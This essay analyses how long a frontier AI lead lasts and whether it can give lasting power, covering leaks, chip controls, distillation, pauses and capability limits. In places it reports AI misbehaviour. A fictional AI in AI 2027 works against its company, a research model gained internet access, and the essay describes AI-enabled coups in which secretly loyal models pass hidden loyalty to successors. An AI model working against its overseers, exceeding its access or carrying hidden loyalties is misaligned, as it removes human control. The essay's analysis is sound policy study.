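Secrets are hard to keep in an industry where people talk. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They later connected the rumour to Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. OpenAI's agents needed only four days to produce a proof. When OpenAI then contacted the pair, it learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. The rumour was wrong, but OpenAI had still learned from it that such problems were within reach.

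Using an AI product can also reveal information to the company that sells it. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use helped improve its models. A developer whose staff use a rival's tools takes a similar risk.

Information about a model still leaks when access is restricted, but more slowly. About 200 organisations were due to have Mythos Preview by the summer, and any of their employees could describe what it did. The first partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in software. Each flaw needs a fix, and attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 has already turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, so a follower's model can use some of the leader's discoveries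 without being as good at finding flaws.

Because of the joint statement on cryptography, every other laboratory now knows that AI can find the weaknesses in the older systems and that they lie in the mathematics. As with the four-minute mile, knowing that it can be done helps others do it, although their search could still be long.

Rivals may not need a leak if their own models are good enough. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Voss, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, 2026). The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model found a faster method on 16 October (Anthropic, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*,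 2026). If Anthropic had hidden the result, OpenAI's announcement would have ended the secrecy ten days later.

The two companies' internal models were thus probably close to each other that month, even if both were far ahead of what the public could use. But simultaneous announcements are weaker evidence than simultaneous discoveries, because a company that hears of a rival's result has good reason to publish its own immediately. Neither company had much to gain from keeping its result secret. Anthropic's method beats simple trial and error only for problems with more than 10^10000 variables, far more than any computer could store. Outsiders also don't hear about discoveries that one company made alone and kept secret.

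The cryptographic weaknesses are a better test because both companies had reasons to keep them secret, and each still found some. The statement doesn't establish that they found the same ones. It warns that "American labs are not the only research labs", but gives no example of a foreign lab with similar findings. In all three cases, the parallel work involved OpenAI and people at Anthropic. These cases are good evidence that neither company can keep a hidden lead over the other for long, but much weaker evidence that Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek is equally close behind their internal models.

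## How long a lead must last to give lasting power

The conversion time is how long a leader needs to turn its lead into something lasting, such as wealth, weapons, control of an institution or a way to keep rivals out. A leader whose nearest follower is six months behind can complete a three-month conversion before anyone else has the same AI. If the conversion takes three years, the follower will have that AI for the last two and a half of them.

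In most recent measurements, followers are three to eight months behind. But American developers have led Chinese ones for far longer than that, because they kept improving their models before the Chinese developers caught up. Which period matters depends on what the leader wants. To break into a rival's military networks, it may need a new capability only once, so the lag is the period that matters. Wealth builds up over years, so it depends on how much the leader gains from being a few months ahead and how long it can stay ahead.

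### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom expected that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, a project months ahead of its rivals would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the transition took decades, he thought several projects would probably go through it at the same time. If it took months or a few years, he thought either outcome was possible.

Recent forecasts by people who expect rapid change fall within this uncertain range. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, AI takes nine months to go from matching the best programmers to surpassing people at all mental work. By 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for a similar step was about one year and Lifland's about two, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. On those estimates, a follower six months behind would begin the step when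 the leader was a half or a quarter of the way through it, so the leader would still have a competitor, though it might be far more capable by then.

Getting there first is also easier than overpowering everyone else. In a discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, one estimate was that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. Today's leaders start from a higher base, but Anthropic's sales, about $68 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate, would have to grow some 700-fold to reach $50 trillion, which is still less than half of world output.

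Christiano thought that governments would probably seize the assets of such a dominant firm before it could overpower them. The exception was a sudden change that few people saw coming. If AI research became the world's most valuable activity within months, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. Governments now watch AI companies closely, so they are less likely to be taken by surprise than in 2014, although they may not know what a company's unreleased models can do.

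The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, several times as long as the present lag in AI, and didn't use them to rule the world. Participants in Grace's discussion disagreed about whether it could have. One thought it could have bombed Soviet cities and replaced its bombs quickly while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion. The case is weak evidence about how long a lead must last to give lasting power, because a country may have a decisive advantage and choose not to use it.

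### When months are worth decades

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even gradual progress can produce such an advantage. Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. If progress becomes 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. If it becomes 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months should be worth as much. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

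Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, gives the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what such a lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition of similar size, with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, defeated it in a ground war of about 100 hours.

A short lead is worth that much only if weapons technology advances extremely fast:

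speed-up needed = years of advantage needed ÷ lead in years

| Lead | Speed-up that makes it worth 20 years | Speed-up that makes it worth 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 times | 120 times |
| 6 months | 40 times | 60 times |
| 8 months | 30 times | 45 times |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal a five-year lead at the old pace, which would help in a war but wouldn't usually decide it. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in 2026 as before, and nobody has shown a similar acceleration in weapons technology.

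Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the 2019 argument, the assumption that a lead measured in months would hold steady as progress sped up. Suppose a leader has 100 useful ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the follower needs only about five weeks to gain 100 ideas, and the leader must keep 1,000 ideas to itself to stay a year ahead.

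In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo compares this to two cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind pushes both, the distance grows only a little and the time between them shrinks. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, its lead in months will shrink dramatically. "My original argument was wrong," Kokotajlo concluded, though a company that did 30 percent of the important research itself would still probably gain a decisive advantage. The argument therefore depends on how much the leader discovers by itself and keeps secret.

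The leader must also build the weapons. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb. Kokotajlo uses this case to show that stolen secrets don't close a gap at once, but it also shows that turning knowledge into weapons can take years. Hacking is faster because it needs no new factories. In *AI 2027*, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Against a nuclear power, such an attack would have to disable nearly every missile, since a few surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's cities.

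### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive advantage peacefully, by growing until other economies are tiny beside its own. The value of a lead then depends on how much the leader grows before the follower starts growing in the same way. A RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, a leader that started six months early would end up only 1.9 percent richer relative to its follower. The table compares this with much faster growth, for two economies that start equal.

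| Growth caused by AI | Leader's relative size with a 3-month lag | With a 6-month lag | With an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 points a year | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.03 times |
| Doubling every year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Doubling every 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| Doubling every month | 8 times | 64 times | 256 times |

Only the last of these cases exceeds the 100-fold gap that the leader in Sytsma's model typically took about ten years to reach. In that model the leader pulls further ahead each year, whereas the table assumes the follower repeats the leader's growth a few months later.

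Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers a company that acquires $1 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, and then has nine months before a rival matches its AI. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so the company would have to double its own every month to overtake everyone else. Davidson expected capital to double about once a year soon after AI could do all human mental work, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. In a later note, he called fast enough doubling more plausible because AI might already be far beyond human ability when the company started to build.

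A large country starts much closer to lasting power. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output. Once a country produces more than half, the other countries can't outgrow it by trading among themselves. If the United States reached that point, Davidson thinks it could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would want to sell that technology abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. German factories might therefore build new robots designed by American AI, and Germany could tax the proceeds.

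In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how fast others could copy the leader. Kokotajlo argued that engineers who take apart a new product work at human speed, even if AI designed it 100 times as fast as people could. Davidson replied that those engineers would have AI too. They came closer to agreeing once they considered how good that AI would be. Davidson estimated that, at the speeds in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He accepted that copying might then be too slow.

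But software will eventually reach its limits, and followers will then have AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader still needs many years to build its factories and robots, others have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects industrial growth to happen partly while AI is still improving, and to be fast enough for the leader to control over half of the world economy before a rival six months behind catches up. Davidson doubts that physical capital would double in under three months so soon.

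How long a lead must last also depends on firms the leader can't easily replace. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. If ASML dislikes the leader's offer, it can wait six months and deal with the follower. Kokotajlo thinks a leader with vastly superhuman AI could buy ASML, steal its data or hire away its suppliers. These are reasonable guesses about an AI that doesn't exist, but a shorter lead strengthens ASML's position.

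When growth slows, followers on the same path catch up, so even a 256-fold advantage can disappear. Davidson uses space as an example of how a leader could keep its advantage. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources, and would keep them after others had matched its technology. Its lead would then have to last only until the claim was secure.

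### The years that adoption takes

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain economic power by spreading a general technology through many industries, more than by inventing it or dominating the newest sector. Before the First World War, German companies led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically. It had trained many ordinary engineers, who brought new machinery into one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and several kinds of chip, but the United States was better at using computers across its economy.

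Ding argues that a few months' lead in the best AI model matters little if a country lacks people who can apply it. A follower that adopts AI more widely could become more powerful without ever reaching the frontier. The argument also implies that an advantage in adoption can last far longer than secrecy about the technology. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The technologies of the Industrial Revolution stopped being secret long ago, though many things besides slow adoption held Mali back.

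In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Organisations using AI in medicine or other dangerous work will also want evidence that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only a small share of their working hours.

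Businesses have since bought AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 12-fold in the year to September 2026. Such spending makes a delay of several decades look less likely for office work and programming, though it doesn't prove that customers have reorganised their work or become more productive. An AI that can do a whole job also requires less reorganisation than one that helps with parts of it.

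If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a lead of three to eight months is far too short to convert into economic dominance. Their argument applies less to uses that need few adopters. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, and an intelligence agency can use one to hack a rival without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it.

### Followers abroad and at home

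A follower protects people from the leader only if it is able and willing to stop what the leader is doing. Chinese models six months behind may make an American government hesitate to attack China. But they don't help an American court if the president ignores its orders, or Congress if an AI company gains control of the government.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a state have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

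Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen, and a lead matters differently in each. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI that obeys one person. That would require AI good enough for the work, but not a lead over other developers. Company insiders could secretly train a model to serve them. The model would have to be good enough for the government to choose it, but the hidden loyalty could persist after a rival overtook them, particularly if the model helped train its successors. Finally, a small group could have sole access to AI exceptionally good at hacking, planning or designing weapons. That group would have to act before anyone able to resist it got similar AI.

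A coup may take days, but preparing for it could take years. In *AI 2027*, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the American military's adoption of AI. Outsiders might notice the preparations, but courts, elections and legislatures don't speed up when technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last century's events happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and people have a tenth of the time to respond. A six-month lead is shorter than many court cases, so someone using one to seize power at home might finish before the institutions meant to restrain them had reached a decision.

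Kokotajlo has also come to see this as the more likely route for a company. In the later review, Kokotajlo imagines a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, rather than fighting a war against it. The corporation would then have an army and the power to make laws, without having to outgrow the world economy first.

*AI 2027* shows how a foreign follower could strengthen the leader at home. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. AI makes OpenBrain's research 25 times as fast as it would be with people alone, and DeepCent's ten times as fast. In two months, OpenBrain makes as much progress in algorithms as people alone would make in four years. When researchers find signs that OpenBrain's AI is working against the company, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to stop using the AI because a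 pause could let DeepCent take the lead.

Other American companies in the scenario are about six months behind and ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president already supports OpenBrain. The White House also prepares a plan to seize rivals' data centres for OpenBrain if China threatens to catch up, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. After a leak and a public outcry, the government forms a joint committee with OpenBrain's leaders to oversee the company. OpenBrain is then less free to act alone, but the small committee has enormous power. The scenario is fiction and can't show how likely any of this is, but it illustrates why a close race between countries doesn't guarantee competition within them.

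### Leadership by a group

In the age of empires, no country had a lasting decisive advantage over all the others, but a handful of them divided much of the world. Kokotajlo wrote in 2019 that any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others hadn't stood in its way. The great powers' rivalry protected them from each other, but it did little to protect the people they ruled.

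AI companies could hold a similar position. Suppose four companies overtake one another every two months and everyone else stays six months behind. None of the four leads for long, but outsiders never have AI as good as the group's. Over ten years the four could collect most of the profit from new AI, gain influence over governments and reserve most of the chips. The group would have time for the slow routes to power, which a company with a two-month lead can't complete.

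As long as the four compete, they limit each other's power. Customers can switch, so the companies can't charge whatever they like, and a company that finds a rival planning a coup has AI good enough to help expose the plot. That protection ends if the companies act together. Countries can also act together. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could in principle outgrow everyone else as a trading bloc.

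Members of such a group would have reason to distrust each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the 51. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could reassure them, as could AI that enforced a promise not to split.

A leading group can also change its members without growing, as it did when Meta and xAI fell behind and later recovered. If only companies with owners as rich as Meta's and xAI's can join, control of AI could stay concentrated for decades even as the leading companies change.

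## How governments and companies lengthen or shorten a lead

A follower's lag depends partly on government policies that influence which chips it can get, and on what leading companies decide to sell, publish and protect. In November 2026 Zhipu was behind schedule on its next flagship model, and people familiar with the matter partly blamed American measures for the delay.

### Chip controls

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A follower with fewer chips trains smaller models and runs fewer experiments. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, halving a follower's compute adds nearly four months to its lag. If its compute stops growing but its software still improves threefold a year, it falls another six months behind every year.

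Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that in 2022 some experts put the American lead at three years or more. It has since shrunk to months. The lag might have been even shorter without export controls, so the narrowing doesn't prove that they failed. Chinese developers also found ways around them. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports that the US government alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds.

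Technical evidence followed in November. Before training, a chip fills a model's weights with random numbers in a pattern that depends on the type of chip, and traces of that pattern survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies match an older generation. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, because Chinese companies could also rent such chips abroad.

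A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this renting. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) puts the licence threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A Blackwell chip does more than twice as many calculations a second as an H100, so the threshold is roughly 300 Blackwells. Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months.

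Moonshot soon dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each new model were still three months behind the frontier at release, a one-year gap between releases would raise Moonshot's average lag from six months to nine.

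That forecast comes from anonymous sources, and the rule is too new to show whether the forecast is right. Companies that already rent out chips have 90 days to get a licence. Moonshot is also looking for suppliers in Europe and plans to try Chinese chips.

Anthropic is among the strongest supporters of the export controls. After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, Amodei argued in an essay that ChinaTalk quotes that the company's releases made the controls even more important. In July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter controls (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). One objection is that the controls push China to replace American chips sooner. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model. China's government seems willing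 to accept some delay in order to replace American chips, since Ferreira reports that Moonshot had to get around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls.

### Distillation and the nine-month forecast

Restricting distillation makes a follower pay for more of its own training data and research. It also supports the chip controls, because a developer with little compute gains most from training on a rival's outputs. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that wider use of distillation could undercut the controls.

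According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), published on 26 November, DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally in October that losing all access to distillation could increase their lag behind the best American models from 3–6 months to 9. The article names no source for this, though it overlaps heavily with a Reuters report that The Business Times carried the same day. A day later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The headline attributes this to export controls as well as the crackdown on distillation, but the figure seems to come from the DeepSeek estimate, which was about distillation alone.

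The nine-month figure is therefore one company's forecast for a complete cutoff that hasn't happened, but it is plausible. It implies that distillation brings DeepSeek three to six months closer to the frontier, which at ninefold annual growth is equivalent to having 1.7 to three times as much compute. That roughly fits Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving. Nine months also has a precedent, since Chinese developers took that long to pass o3.

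American companies have made distillation harder. Radar Digital reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attackers may find methods that OpenAI didn't test, and they can still train on the answers that customers see. Even so, one of The Business Times' sources partly blames such safeguards for the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5. Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, but it may now come out in the first quarter of 2027 or later.

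Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to distil, which limits what safeguards at two companies can achieve. Moonshot disputes that distillation explains K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's design.

Opponents of the crackdown argue that all AI developers borrow from one another. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. One difference is that Chinese developers published those models' weights for others to use, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

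### Security and secrecy

Good security keeps a leader from suddenly losing its lead through stolen weights. Its benefit is hard to measure because it consists of thefts that didn't happen. Hardly anyone argues for weaker protection, but strict limits on who can use a model and its code also slow the leader's own researchers.

Secrecy about methods has a smaller and steadier effect. At ninefold growth, keeping each new method secret for six months adds about three months to a follower's lag. Companies say they keep methods secret to avoid speeding up their rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how fast AI research is accelerating, and it holds back American competitors as much as Chinese ones.

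### Helping followers

Open-weight releases currently help American companies more than the best Chinese developers. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo is 84 days further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot has little to gain from it. Chow reports that the US government is considering restricting Chinese open-weight models in the United States. A ban would leave American users with older open models, but Moonshot would lose only some customers.

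Governments can also pay for a follower's chips or give its researchers access to public ones. If the leader's compute grows ninefold a year, tripling a follower's compute cuts its lag by six months. To keep that gain, the government must then increase its support as fast as the leader increases its spending. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-notice compute in one quarter of 2026, so the whole fund would cover about a year of such purchases. Public compute on this scale could help many universities and smaller companies, but it would probably not produce a new leader.

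### Pauses and limits

A leader can also shorten its lead by pausing its own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. If its rivals kept working, the pause shortened OpenAI's lead by at most 11 days. That is about an eighth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag in early December, or 0.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the frontier's recent pace. The pause mattered more in the race with other American companies, because a typical leading model stays on top for about seven weeks, and 11 days is more than a fifth of that.

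A pause by all the leading American companies could last much longer before a Chinese developer caught up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that the usual estimates of the lag don't show how long. It separates what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. During a pause, they would have no newer American models to distil. If DeepSeek's researchers are right, and DeepSeek then progressed at the leaders' old pace, it could take about nine months to draw level, instead of three to six, if the pause were combined with a complete block on distillation.

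On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal is less drastic than a pause. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

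Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between eight equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at coding or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

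Any limit of this kind shortens the lead, however the limit is measured, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait. A leader that is three months ahead and needs two months to prove its safeguards keeps a lead of only one month. A follower must also stop at the limit if it has signed the same agreement, but otherwise it can continue. The limits would therefore need to apply to Chinese developers, or the American lead would have to be long enough to cover the wait.

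### RAND's simulated interventions

Sytsma used the RAND model to test two packages of measures that a follower could take once the leader was already five times as rich. The tests covered only runs in which the leader would otherwise have become 100 times as rich within 20 years. Under full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and reinvestment. Under ecosystem containment, the follower limits the leader's sales in other countries through standards, procurement rules and similar barriers.

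| What drives the lead | Policy | 100-fold gap avoided: weak version | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing research | Denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Self-reinforcing research | Containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Reinvestment or learning from use | Denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Reinvestment or learning from use | Containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Denial works well against reinvestment because it weakens several links in the same loop. When hardware is scarce, the gap grows if β × μ is greater than t × (h + μ). If β is 0.5, μ is 0.06, t is −0.15 and h is −0.20, the left side is 0.030 and the right side is 0.021, so the gap grows. Medium denial cuts β and μ by a fifth each and lowers t by 0.04 and h by 0.02. This reduces the left side to 0.019 and raises the right side to 0.033, so the gap shrinks. Containment mostly changes how AI spreads through the economy, which is not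 part of this condition.

If research reinforces itself, t is positive and the gap keeps growing until something makes t negative. Denial lowers t by only 0.02 to 0.06, while t can be as high as 0.5. Denial's poor results therefore depend partly on how strong Sytsma assumed the policies to be. A policy that cut t by 0.3 would do far better, though it is hard to think of one that a follower could impose on a leader.

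Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The simulations support this best for leads built on self-reinforcing research, where strong denial prevented the 100-fold gap about 25 percent of the time if it began early and 12 percent if it began when the lead was fivefold. For the other leads, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early starting points, and the strength of the denial mattered a great deal. That result rests on only about 80 runs.

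The simulations also don't show whether a real follower could carry out these policies. China can't cut off America's chip supply as America can cut off China's, although it could restrict some of the minerals that chipmakers need. The leader in the model also doesn't retaliate.

### Time for caution or power for a few

A longer lead can leave more time for caution. A company six months ahead can spend three months testing a dangerous model and still release it first. But nothing forces the company to use the time this way. It could spend all six months extending its lead, or help a government use the model against its opponents.

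In an essay that Semafor summarises, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of advanced AI for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic would benefit from rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. That is a reason to examine the rules closely, but it doesn't reduce the risks.

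Spreading AI faster makes it harder for one company or government to dominate the rest. It lets a small country run a model that no foreign company can switch off, and it lets researchers check the leaders' claims. But it also gives criminals better tools. People can use GLM 5.3, for example, to turn security fixes into attacks, and Zhipu can't take the model back. Defenders get the same tools, but a hospital may take months to update its software, and an attacker needs only one flaw.

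Policies differ in whose lead they lengthen. Chip controls hold back Chinese developers but leave American companies to compete with and watch each other. They do nothing to ease fears of American power in other countries. A company that keeps its work secret and its models unreleased gains an advantage over everyone else, including its own government. Anthropic's staged release of Mythos Preview gave some defenders a head start without giving attackers the model, but Anthropic chose most of the terms. Independent inspectors inside the leading companies could make a long lead less dangerous without handing the models to anyone else, as long as the companies didn't decide what the inspectors could see and report.
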